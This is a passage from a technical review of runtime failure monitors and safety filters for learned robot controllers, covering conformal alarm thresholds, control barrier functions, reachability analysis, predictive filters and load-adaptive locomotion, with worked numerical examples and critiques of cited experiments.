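Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate per run, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new normal run then triggers a false alarm only if it has the highest score of the 20. If the new run resembles the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to score highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

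This argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. It doesn't require knowing how the detector works.

If k is greater than n, no such value exists and the method cannot set a threshold. The number of calibration runs must therefore be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% bound needs 19 runs, and a 0.5% bound needs 199. With RAPT's three calibration runs, the lowest possible bound would be 25% per run. Those runs total three minutes and contain 9,000 readings per channel at 50 Hz, but the readings are not independent because they are taken only 20 milliseconds apart.

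The bound also holds only on average over possible calibrations. With exactly 199 runs, the false-alarm rate averages about 0.5%, but about one calibration in 20 would produce a threshold with a true rate above 1.5%.

Conformal calibration on normal runs limits a monitor's false alarms but not its missed detections. A monitor that ignored the robot and output one random number per run could be calibrated to raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs, but it would miss at least 95% of abnormal ones. Testers have to run the robot with actual faults to learn the missed-detection rate.

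The false-alarm bound can also fail if the dynamics change after calibration. Suppose the highest scores in normal runs average 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a bell-shaped distribution. A threshold of 13.3 gives false alarms in 5% of runs. The owner then fits a harmless but heavier gripper, which raises the average to 13, and 44% of runs now trigger an alarm. The first of these alarms is useful, because the robot really has changed. Once the owner has checked the gripper, the rest are a nuisance, and restoring the bound takes a new set of calibration runs. (Thresholds that update during operation are an alternative, with risks of their own.)

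### FAIL-Detect on robot arms

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied conformal thresholds to robot arms that had learned from demonstrations. Their method, FAIL-Detect, needs only successful runs, so nobody has to cause drops and collisions to collect examples of failure.

FAIL-Detect reduces each observation to a single score. In the most consistent version, a network learns to turn observations from successful runs into numbers that look like standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger numbers, and the score is the sum of the numbers' squares. Another version, *random network distillation*, trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate only for inputs like those in training, so a large copying error indicates an unfamiliar input.

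The threshold changes during the task because reaching for a towel and folding it have different normal scores. At each moment, it equals the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin calculated from a second group. The margin is large enough to cover the largest rise above the average in 95% of the second group's runs. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so it would measure how far scores fall below the average.

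Xu and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes that raise no alarm. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. If 5% of successes triggered alarms, a balanced accuracy of 74% would mean the detector caught only 53% of failures. Both figures use whichever score worked best in each test, but a deployer has to choose a score in advance and should expect somewhat worse results.

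In five of the eight hardware settings, Xu and colleagues had too few calibration runs on the real robot to achieve their intended 5% bound. Setting the margin for that bound requires at least 19 runs. The smallest number they had was 12, for which the lowest possible bound is 7.7%.

In hardware tests, Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions after calibration. They crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced a white towel with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, most methods performed worse, and some flagged almost every successful run as a failure. The researchers note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and arguably deserved an alarm. Thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but to collect those runs, a deployer must first operate the robot there with a poorly calibrated monitor.

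None of these tests changed an object's mass or friction. FAIL-Detect did respond to physical events. In one simulated task, its score jumped as a nut slipped from the gripper, so it detected the drop quickly but too late to prevent it.

A detector that scores one moment at a time can also miss failures that develop gradually. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures that arise from several related errors over a run, and its monitor, Sentinel, checks whether successive plans contradict each other. But sampling enough plans is slow. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a check of this kind took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

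### An alarm budget for one day

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret until it is converted into alarms per day. For example, a robot that works eight hours a day on two-minute tasks performs 240 tasks a day. For this robot, the table shows the expected number of false alarms per day at each rate and the minimum calibration needed to guarantee that rate.

| False-alarm rate per task | False alarms per day | Calibration runs | Calibration time |
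|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 19 | 38 minutes |
| 1% | 2.4 | 99 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 199 | 6.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 999 | 33 hours |

To guarantee an average of at most one false alarm a day, the robot needs about a day of normal calibration runs, and a limit of one a week needs about a week. In hardware tests, RAPT raised one false alarm in 15 runs. If that rate applied to these tasks, the robot would raise 16 false alarms a day, with a plausible range from one every two or three days to 77 a day.

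The budget also has to include real faults. If one task in 200 is abnormal, the robot has 1.2 abnormal tasks a day. A detector that catches 89% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 13 alarms a day, only one of them for a real fault. Operators may well start to ignore the alarms. The detector will also miss a real fault about once a week.

False-alarm rates per control step are even more misleading. Eight hours at 50 Hz contain 1.44 million steps, so a rate of 0.1% per step would flag 1,440 of them.

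Mahato and Ren found a similar problem with a monitor that reads the internal activations of the OpenVLA model. In simulated tasks with partly blocked camera images, the monitor had an AUC of 0.972 for identifying the moments before a failure. With normal images, it still averaged 3.3 warnings per task, which would be about 800 a day in this example. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the model failed 43% of the tasks even with normal images. But the result shows that a monitor with an excellent AUC can still give too many warnings to be usable.

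A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged readings before it acts. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), the failure predictor calls a person only if at least five of the last ten states look like failures. If each state had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, five or more out of ten would be flagged only 0.006% of the time. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, so the benefit is smaller. At 50 Hz, the rule also delays the response to a sudden fault by at least 80 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 12 centimetres.

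### What an alarm should trigger

How the robot responds to an alarm should depend on how urgent the danger is and how much harm an unnecessary response would do. Slowing down usually does little harm, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so even a weak alarm can justify it. If the alarm persists, the robot can put down what it is holding, refuse new tasks and call a person. An abrupt stop or a controlled fall needs stronger evidence, because either can cause an accident.

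Some systems try to filter out harmless alarms first. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes unusual observations to a vision-language model, which discards those that do not threaten the task. This could remove alarms about a new tablecloth, but it could also dismiss a correct alarm about a load the camera cannot see.

For a walking robot, the decision to hand over to a fallback controller depends on whether that controller can still recover. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a network to estimate this for a Unitree G1 by predicting how close a balancing controller can bring the robot to a steady upright stance within three seconds. Their monitor switches to the balancing controller if the network predicts a poor recovery or if the state is unfamiliar.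 It detects unfamiliar states with a form of random network distillation.

In simulation, the monitor never interrupted normal walking when the robot was not pushed. With pushes lasting up to 0.3 seconds, it intervened in 20% of trials and reduced falls from 12.2% to 8.9%. Feng and colleagues report that it predicted every fall, so the remaining falls happened despite a warning. The monitor helped more when the walking controller had severe sensor faults. Without pushes, it reduced falls from 35% to 11%, although the balancing controller took over in 93% of trials. For the real robot, Feng and colleagues give only a demonstration, and they say the monitor's outputs are not calibrated.

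The monitor can also miss changes in parameters it doesn't observe, such as the robot's mass. It receives the robot's posture and speeds, but not its commands or mass. Training varied the body mass, so the monitor's prediction is an average over the loads included in training. A much heavier robot in an ordinary posture could therefore look familiar and recoverable, even if the balancing controller could no longer hold it up. A detector based on prediction error could reveal the extra load earlier, while the robot still has time to slow down and release the load.

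## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors, whereas a runtime monitor can raise an alarm only after something about the robot looks wrong.

### An untrusted controller, a check and a fallback

In *runtime assurance*, engineers treat the learned controller as untrusted and add two components that are simple enough to analyse: a check on each action and a fallback controller. They do this because nobody can read through a network's millions of parameters and confirm that it will never command a dangerous motion.

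Suppose the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from its current state. The check passes a proposed action only if the fallback could still do so from the predicted next state. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. Either way, the robot stays in states from which the fallback works, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. This argument holds whatever the learned controller proposes, but it requires that the next state be predicted correctly and that the fallback work on the real robot.

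*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for robot arms. At each step, the software samples about a thousand arm positions near the current one and tests them for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It then removes the parts of this region that contain collisions until a statistical test finds that few collisions remain. If the remaining region leaves too little room in the direction of the proposed action, the software shortens the action. If the region still fails the test after 12 rounds, the fallback is to move the arm to the middle of the region.

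The team put a cylinder in the usual path of a real seven-jointed arm whose learned controller had trained without one. The arm hit the cylinder in all 25 runs, sometimes lightly and sometimes hard enough to knock it over. With the check and the fallback, the arm had no collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. Task success fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the fallback moved the arm away from the cylinder and the learned controller moved it back.

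The choice of fallback also affects task success. In a simulation with a different arm, replacing this fallback with a plain stop cut the success rate from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

X-Safe checks only geometry. It tests whether the commanded joint positions are free of collisions and assumes that the arm reaches them. An arm that sags 6 centimetres under an unexpected dumbbell could hit a table that the commanded position clears. The statistical test also shows only that at most 2% of the region is in collision, with 99.5% confidence, and the learned controller might command a position in that part. A check that covers payload and friction has to include the dynamics, and there are three common ways to build one.

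### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant. If h is a distance and α is 10 per second, h may fall at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres, up to half that rate when it is 5 centimetres, and not at all when it is zero. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always obeys the rule therefore never leaves the set.

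The filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that obeys the rule:

minimise |action − proposed action|², subject to (gradient of h) · f(state, action) ≥ −α × h

In this formula, f is the state's rate of change according to the model, and multiplying it by the gradient of h gives the rate of change of h. For many robots the rule is linear in the motor torques, so the problem is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

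For a braking robot, the gap to a person would be a poor choice of h. The gap shrinks at the robot's current speed whatever the action is, since braking has to change the speed first. The spare distance works better:

h = gap − v² / (2b)

where v is the speed and b the deceleration that the filter assumes the robot can reach. Braking at a deceleration u changes h at the rate −v × (1 − u/b), so the rule becomes

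u ≥ b × (1 − αh/v)

This example sets b to 3 metres per second squared and ignores the reaction time for now. At a speed of 1.5 metres per second and a gap of 0.475 metres, h is 0.1 metres. With α at 10 per second, the filter then requires braking of at least 1 metre per second squared. When h reaches zero, it requires the full 3 metres per second squared.

The hard part is finding a valid h, meaning one for which some action within the motors' limits satisfies the rule at every state where h is zero or more. For a robot moving along a line, this takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody has a general method for a humanoid with dozens of joints.

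### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the safe region instead of relying on an engineer's guess. It assigns a value to every state:

V(state) = the largest, over all possible courses of action, of the smallest clearance that ever follows

At least one course of action avoids failure if V is positive, and none does if V is negative. For the braking robot, the best course is full braking, and V is again the gap minus v²/(2b). The states where V is at least zero form the largest region in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, so a filter based on V interferes no more than necessary.

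Calculating V exactly means covering the whole state space. With 50 grid points per variable, a robot with one position and one speed needs 2,500 points. An arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would need about 6 × 10²³. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit of grids at about six variables. They trained a network to approximate V for their 14-variable arm, and they state that the result has no formal guarantee.

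In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) used a less computationally intensive approximation for a simulated race car. From each training state, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres through a learned model of the car. They labelled the state according to the largest clearance that any of the manoeuvres could maintain for 1.5 seconds, and trained a network to predict the label. They then used the network as h in a barrier filter. The 22 manoeuvres may not include the best one, so the simulations can underestimate the available clearance, but they cannot overestimate it if the model of the car is accurate.

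The labels show that clearance alone is a poor measure of safety at high speed. Among states outside an obstacle, failure was already unavoidable in 4.4% of those above 4 metres per second, compared with only 0.3% of those below 1 metre per second.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches at every step for a complete safe continuation. It chooses a sequence of actions whose first member is as close as possible to the proposed action, subject to three conditions:

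1. Each state follows from the previous one according to the model.
2. Every state in the sequence is safe.
3. The last state lies in a region where the robot is known to be able to stay safe.

The robot carries out the plan's first action, and the search starts again. The third condition ensures that if the search finds one plan, another exists at the next step, because the robot can follow the rest of the old plan and then take an action that keeps it inside the safe region. Without this condition, a 0.6-second plan could end with the robot 1 centimetre from a wall at full speed.

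Wang and colleagues use the same structure in a controller that plans for the task and for safety together, rather than correcting another controller's actions. Its end condition is a learned V of at least 0.05.

| Method | What it must know | Work before deployment | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A valid h, and how actions change the state at this moment | Finding h by hand or by training | One small optimisation, 7 to 8 ms for Vamsi and colleagues' filter |
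| Reachability | Dynamics, motor limits and obstacles over the whole range of states | Very heavy, or training a network that approximates V | Evaluating V and its gradient |
| Predictive filter | Dynamics over the whole plan, and a safe region to end in | Finding the safe end region | Optimising a whole plan, about 30 ms on average for Wang and colleagues' controller |

The times come from different computers and robots, so only their orders of magnitude can be compared. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, planning time varied widely and averaged close to the 40 milliseconds available per step, so some plans probably arrived late.

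### Where the proof uses the model

Each method's safety proof fails at a different step if the dynamics model f is wrong. A barrier filter uses f to compute the rate of change of the barrier function h. Reachability analysis uses f to predict the possible futures, then computes the best and worst cases over them. In a predictive filter, the rest of the previous plan remains valid only if the robot has reached the state that f predicted. An unexpected load changes the robot's real dynamics, but all three methods continue to allow actions based on the old f.

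The robot described earlier brakes at 3 metres per second squared when empty and at 2 when loaded. A barrier filter built for the empty robot requires full braking when h reaches zero, which, according to its model, stops h from falling. But when the loaded robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, h keeps falling at 1.5 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.5 metres per second, so the robot leaves the safe set even though every command obeyed the filter's rule. With the reaction time included, the filter allows the robot to travel at 1.5 metres per second until it is 0.60 metres from a person, and the loaded robot then hits the person at about 0.9 metres per second.

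### The margin for model error

If engineers can put a bound on the model's error, they can restore the proof. Suppose the true rate of change of the state differs from the modelled rate by at most ε, and a change of one unit in the state changes h by at most L. Then

true rate of change of h ≥ modelled rate − Lε

so the filter is safe on the real robot if it demands

modelled rate of change of h ≥ −αh + Lε

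The extra term is the sensitivity of h multiplied by the largest model error. Jin and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for a filter that works in discrete steps and note that a more accurate model needs a proportionally smaller margin.

For the braking robot, the error in the deceleration is at most 1 metre per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, h changes by v/b, or 0.5 metres, for each metre per second of speed. The margin is therefore 0.5 metres per second, which equals the rate at which the loaded robot's h was falling.

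Adding this margin to the rule isn't enough, though. At h = 0 the filter would now demand 4 metres per second squared of braking, which neither robot can deliver. The robot has to start braking earlier, so the safe set itself has to shrink. The shortfall of 0.5 metres per second declines as the robot slows, and by the time it stops the total is 19 centimetres. The braking distances give the same answer:

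extra distance = v²/2 × (1/worst deceleration − 1/assumed deceleration) = 1.125 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.19 metres

The extra distance shrinks at lower speeds, so the robot can slow down instead of keeping further away. The simplest design assumes a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared throughout. The empty robot then keeps more distance than it needs and may not enter a gap it could safely pass through.

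The restored proof covers only errors up to the bound. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the robot can brake at only about 1 metre per second squared, so a filter designed for 2 metres per second squared fails in the same way as the original.

Jin and colleagues tested margins of 0.01 and 0.02 on a simulated arm that had to reach a target among bottles without tipping any of them by more than 15 degrees. The bottles' masses and friction varied, and the filter could not measure them directly. The smaller margin led to more violations. Even with the larger one, some runs with 20 or 40 bottles broke the limit. The worst tilt in those runs averaged 18 to 19 degrees, compared with 46 to 68 degrees without a filter, depending on the number of bottles. Jin and colleagues trained with fixed margins instead of measuring L and ε, so their tests support using a margin but don't establish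 a safety guarantee.

### Filters on altered robots

The strongest evidence that a safety filter's model matters comes from Vamsi and colleagues' tests of a simulated race car. They drove it through 200 obstacle layouts and counted a run as unsafe if the car collided or left the track. At 4 metres per second, an ordinary planner was unsafe in 12 layouts, and adding a conventional barrier filter raised that to 70. The filter's model assumed that tyres never slide and steering responds instantly, so its corrections were wrong for the simulated car.

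The paper's own filter, which used dynamics learned from the car's motion, had no unsafe runs in the same 200 layouts and reached the goal about as often as the planner alone. The filter is called "integral" because it chooses how fast to change the steering and acceleration rather than setting them directly, which lets it respect limits on how quickly the wheels can turn.

They then reduced the tyre friction from the 1.0 used in training and changed nothing else. Each condition had 16 layouts:

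| Friction coefficient | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

This is encouraging, but 16 layouts is a small sample, and Vamsi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference in safety at 0.70. If they used the same paired test as in their main experiment, that value implies the filter's one unsafe run was on a layout that the planner alone handled safely.

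The filter's built-in margin may explain much of the result. The filter caps sideways acceleration at 0.8 times gravity, which is 80% of the grip it assumes. Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.85 can still supply that, but tyres with a coefficient of 0.70 cannot. If this explanation is right, the filter tolerated reduced friction because of the margin, which was running out in the second test.

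Speed also limits the filter. At 6 metres per second the front tyres lost their grip, so turning the wheel further no longer turned the car as the one-step calculation predicted, and the filter steered into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues anticipate this in their error analysis, which bounds the difference between the filter's action and the one that perfect models would give. Part of this bound grows with 1/σ⁴, where σ measures how strongly the action affects h, so halving σ makes that part 16 times larger. They conclude that driving at the limit of grip needs a filter that predicts further ahead. They have not tested the filter on hardware.

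Wang and colleagues tested their controller on a real robot, a seven-jointed Flexiv arm that had to move a heavy load around an obstacle. Their model assumed a load of 6.8 kilograms, but the real load weighed 7.5 kilograms with its mounting hardware. Their controller was safe in 80% of ten trials, compared with 30% for a predictive controller without the learned end condition and 40% for that same predictive controller with a separate filter based on V.

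These results are weak evidence of tolerance to extra weight. No trials used a correctly modelled load, so the claim that the mismatch did not affect performance was not tested. A 1,000 Hz position controller also compensated for part of the error, and the arm moved slowly for safety. The obstacle existed only in software, which protected the arm but meant that no trial involved real contact. If all three methods were equally good, differences as large as 8 against 3 and 8 against 4 would appear about 7% and 17% of the time. In 100 simulated trials with a shorter plan, the separate filter did as well as the new controller (83% and 81% safe), so its poor results on hardware may be partly due to chance.

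When the dynamics are too complex for equations, a filter can also make the robot less safe. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two simulated tasks in water. In one, a robot used a jet to push a cube into a target area. In the other, it paddled two floating objects together.

| Condition | Safe runs, pushing a cube | Safe runs, gathering objects |
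|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Offline filter | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Online filter | 80.2% | 63.6% |

The offline filter uses a network trained for runs of a fixed length. The online filter calculates a new correction at every step from the latest observation and the actions actually applied. Li and colleagues conclude that a filter must adapt online, but the online network they describe does not learn during the run, so the benefit probably comes from feedback and from training on runs of many lengths.

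"Safe" in this study means that the objects reached the target area, which most people would call success. Li and colleagues don't report the number of runs, but the gathering percentages match 5, 3 and 7 out of 11, so the samples may be very small. They also did not change the water or the objects between training and testing, so the results show that a filter with a poor model can do harm even without a dynamics shift.

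### How a filter can make a robot fall

A correction that avoids an obstacle can make a walking robot fall. For example, a filter might shorten a step to keep the leg clear of a box, causing the foot to land 3 centimetres from where it needs to be for balance. For the 0.9-metre-high humanoid described earlier, that error grows to 13 centimetres by the end of the step.

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, studied safety filters on learned controllers that make a humanoid follow a reference motion. The filter's corrections are a disturbance that such a controller never trained on. Unlike the random pushes of ordinary domain randomisation, they depend on the controller's own commands and continue for as long as it commands the forbidden motion.

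In one simulation, the filter steered the robot's torso away from an obstacle. The robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do with the filter off. While it was still recovering, its hand reached a second obstacle and the filter began to correct that motion too. Unplanned steps like this can also disrupt the filter, because its model depends on which feet are on the ground. The filter already gives priority to corrections that disturb the foot forces and posture least, but it cannot control what the learned controller does next.

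A second problem arises when the reference motion passes through an obstacle. The filter holds the hand back, which increases the tracking error, so the controller pushes harder toward the reference. The filter and the controller work against each other, and the robot starts to shake. The controller also cannot plan around an obstacle that is not in its inputs.

The remedy, called CoFiT, continues training the controller with the filter switched on. The controller receives a description of the nearest constraint, including the value of h, how fast h is changing, and which changes in the action would increase safety. It also receives the last ten steps of this information and of the filter's corrections. Penalties for actions that need correcting are necessary because several proposed actions can lead to the same corrected action, and the original reward would score them all equally.

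Mohnot and colleagues tested two existing controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC, in simulated household scenes. The filter was on in every test, and the table gives the share of time in which the robot violated a constraint:

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
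| CoFiT (also with penalties) | 1.7% | 11.3% |

For TWIST2, most of the improvement came from giving the controller information about the constraint. Training with the filter on was not enough by itself. The remaining violations show that a barrier filter's safety proof does not fully carry over to a humanoid with delays, model error and conflicting constraints.

On a real Unitree G1 reaching towards a basketball, operators had to stop the TWIST2 controller in five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently. With CoFiT, they stopped none of ten, and the share of time spent in violation fell from 47% to 8%. If both versions were equally likely to need stopping, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The SONIC controller needed no stops with either kind of training. CoFiT reduced SONIC's time in violation from 7.6% to 5.2% but increased its tracking error from 5 to 12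 centimetres.

The hardware tests show dangerous instability, but they do not measure how often filters make walking robots fall, because the task was a reach and the operators' stops were not falls. The filter also received the ball's exact position from a motion-capture system. Mohnot and colleagues did not add a payload. A heavier robot accelerates less for the same corrective torque, so corrections would probably have to be larger and last longer. Further training with the filter should therefore include the expected loads.

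### When no safe action exists

Sometimes every available action leads to a violation. If the loaded robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and is 0.70 metres from a person, it cannot avoid contact, whatever the filter does. Constraints can also conflict, for example when a humanoid can keep its balance only by stepping into a space that another constraint forbids.

A filter that insists on satisfying every constraint then has no solution and returns no action at all. Mohnot and colleagues and Vamsi and colleagues avoid this by letting the calculation relax a constraint at a price:

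minimise (size of the correction) + (penalty × amount of relaxation)

Vamsi and colleagues relax the learned safety constraints but not the limits on steering and acceleration, because the car could not carry out a command beyond those limits. Their filter found an action at all 74,590 recorded steps, but since it can relax the safety constraints, those actions were not necessarily safe. Engineers can set a higher penalty for hitting a person than for knocking over a vase, so that the filter allows the less harmful violation first.

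When no action is fully safe, the least bad one can still prevent most of the harm. Full braking removes roughly 84% of the loaded robot's kinetic energy before contact. Li and colleagues' filter instead passes the original action unchanged if the required correction exceeds a threshold, on the grounds that the model is probably wrong. A large correction could equally mean that the action is very dangerous, so handing over to a fallback controller would be safer near people.

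How often the filter relaxes a constraint is also worth recording, because a rise indicates that something about the car or the track has changed. In the race-car tests, the filter relaxed a constraint in 0.16% of steps at normal friction, 1.4% at reduced friction, and 1.0% at the lowest friction. The rate doesn't indicate the size of the change, since it was lower at the lowest friction than at the intermediate level.

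The software may also fail to find a safe action that exists. Wang and colleagues' controller failed in 83 of 500 simulated trials. In 72 of these, its solver had already failed to meet the end condition while the arm was still in the region that the learned V classed as safe. When a solver fails, the robot can carry out the rest of its last valid plan, as the proof for predictive filters suggests. But if the solver failed because an unexpected load pulled the arm off course, the old plan is unreliable too, and only a fallback that tolerates the load will help. For an arm, this may mean holding still, but a walking robot mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stop.

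## Adapting the controller and the filter to the changed dynamics

A safety filter that always assumes the heaviest load restricts an unloaded robot more than necessary, while one that assumes the usual load fails when the load is heavier. A robot can avoid both problems by estimating its dynamics as it moves, if the estimate is accurate and ready in time.

### Controllers that estimate the robot's body

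In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained two networks for the Unitree Go2. The first is a walking controller whose inputs include the robot's trunk mass and the range of each joint. During training the simulator supplied the true values, so the controller learned a different gait for each body. On the real robot these values are unknown, so the second network estimates them from the last 20 readings and actions, which cover 0.4 seconds. The team trained this network on simulated walks with 36 different bodies, where the true values were known.

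A window of about 50 readings gave the most accurate estimates, but Li and colleagues chose 20 to balance accuracy and efficiency. When they changed the simulated robot's mass or joint limits while it was walking, the estimates settled within 0.4 seconds.

They then tested the system on a real Go2, with ten trials for each change. The comparison used the same walking controller but always gave it the description of a normal Go2. A trial failed if the robot fell or any joint moved dangerously fast. The published scores are relative to the best result, and converting them back gives these counts:

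| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg on the trunk | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg on the trunk | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its joint range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its joint range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Adaptation clearly helped, with 23 successes in 40 trials against 5 without it. But the robot still failed half of its trials with a 5-kilogram payload, and most of its trials with a leg limited to 10% of its range, the tightest limit in the table. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as stable walking with a 5-kilogram payload and a fully locked leg. The payloads were also within the training range, which went up to 7 kilograms.

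The comparison controller was a weak baseline because it received an incorrect description of the robot's body. A controller that did not use such a description might have performed better. In the CARO study, for instance, a different small robot carried 6 kilograms with the standard controller. Li and colleagues tested a controller in simulation that used the history directly, without estimating any physical quantity, and it generally performed worse than their system. They did not repeat that comparison on hardware.

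### One-sided loads on narrow beams

A one-sided load is especially dangerous when the robot has no room for a corrective step. In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) had a Go2 walk along narrow beams with sandbags on one side of a basket. Six kilograms of sandbags placed 8 centimetres off the midline move the robot's centre of mass sideways by about 2 centimetres, and the edge of a 10-centimetre beam is only 5 centimetres from its middle.

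LOAD has two networks that read the recent motion. One estimates ten numbers that describe the torso's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia, and it learned from the simulator's true values. The other outputs six numbers with no assigned physical meaning, which training shaped only by whether they helped the robot cross. In simulation, Ren and colleagues compared controllers with different combinations of this information. These are the success rates with 8 kilograms on the left side and an 8-centimetre beam, in 192 runs each:

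| Information beyond the current readings | Successful crossings |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Estimated inertia | 62.0% |
| True inertia | 78.6% |
| Learned history features | 91.7% |
| Learned history features and estimated inertia (LOAD) | 95.3% |

Surprisingly, the history features helped more than perfect knowledge of the load, plausibly because the controller doesn't measure the robot's sideways speed directly and can infer it from a history but not from a mass estimate. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance. Adding the estimate helps more clearly in the versions that use a depth camera to detect the beam, as the real robot does. With an 8-kilogram load on a 10-centimetre beam, LOAD succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs, compared with about 70% for the version with only history features.

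On the real robot, LOAD crossed the 10-centimetre beam with up to 6 kilograms on one side, whereas the version with only history features crossed it only without sandbags. On a 15-centimetre beam, LOAD's limit was 9 kilograms and the other version's was 6. Ren and colleagues report the heaviest load each version carried across, not how often it succeeded, so a deployer should not treat 9 kilograms as a safe working load.

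Training covered loads up to 8 kilograms. Above that, the inertia estimates became less accurate. A controller that received the true inertia also got worse with 10 to 12 kilograms, because it had never learned to walk with such a load, so a better estimator would not have solved the problem. With 12 kilograms, the camera version of LOAD succeeded in fewer than half of its simulated runs at every beam width. Ren and colleagues have not yet tested loads that change during a walk.

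### Time to adapt and time to fall

In Li and colleagues' trials without adaptation, the robot failed after an average of about 4 seconds with the 5-kilogram payload and about 2 seconds with the leg at 10% of its range. An estimate that takes 0.4 seconds would usually be ready well before either failure.

Those robots, however, started their trials with the change already present. A robot has less time to adapt when the change comes suddenly in mid-stride. For a body 30 centimetres above the ground, the inverted-pendulum model from the section on walking robots predicts that an uncorrected balance error grows at a rate of about 5.7 per second, or roughly tenfold in 0.4 seconds, from 1 centimetre to 10. The robot's next steps correct some of this error, but until the estimate settles, the robot still uses the gait for its body before the change. Online adaptation therefore depends on a controller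 that can tolerate the change for half a second before it adapts. Li and colleagues show a real robot withstanding a sudden 5-kilogram load, but they give no success rate for changes in mid-walk.

A slip is even harder to adapt to, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in 0.4 seconds and may fall before it recognises that the floor is wet.

### A filter that updates its predictions

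An adaptive controller can still propose unsafe actions, and a filter that uses the old dynamics may let them through. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) updates both the controller and the filter from the same estimate. It describes the problem as a *constrained hidden-parameter Markov decision process*, in which the hidden parameters θ change between runs but stay fixed within each run. The aim is to do the task as well as possible while keeping the share of steps that lead to an unsafe state below a limit δ.

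Kwon and colleagues do not try to estimate mass or friction as such. They use a *function encoder*, a technique from earlier work by Ingebrand and colleagues, which writes the dynamics as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁ × g₁(state, action) + b₂ × g₂(state, action) + … + bₖ × gₖ(state, action)

The basis functions g are neural networks trained on simulated runs with many values of θ and then held fixed. Only the weights b change during operation. The software chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error on recent transitions, which is fast because it only requires inverting a k-by-k matrix. The controller receives the weights as extra inputs, so it can adapt too.

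At each step, the filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield, works as follows:

1. It checks whether the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the controller's action goes straight through.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the controller, which outputs a probability distribution over actions.
3. It predicts the next state for each candidate with the current weights.
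4. It gives each candidate a score:

score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ

5. It removes all candidates with a score of zero or less and picks at random from the best of the rest. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

Here Γ is a conformal margin, calculated from the errors in recent predictions, and L is the most that the clearance can change when a position changes by one unit, which is 1 for a plain distance. The margin counts twice because the robot and the obstacle could each be off by Γ. Kwon and colleagues set the chance of an error larger than Γ to 2%. With 100 past errors, the margin starts at the 99th smallest, by the rule for conformal thresholds given earlier.

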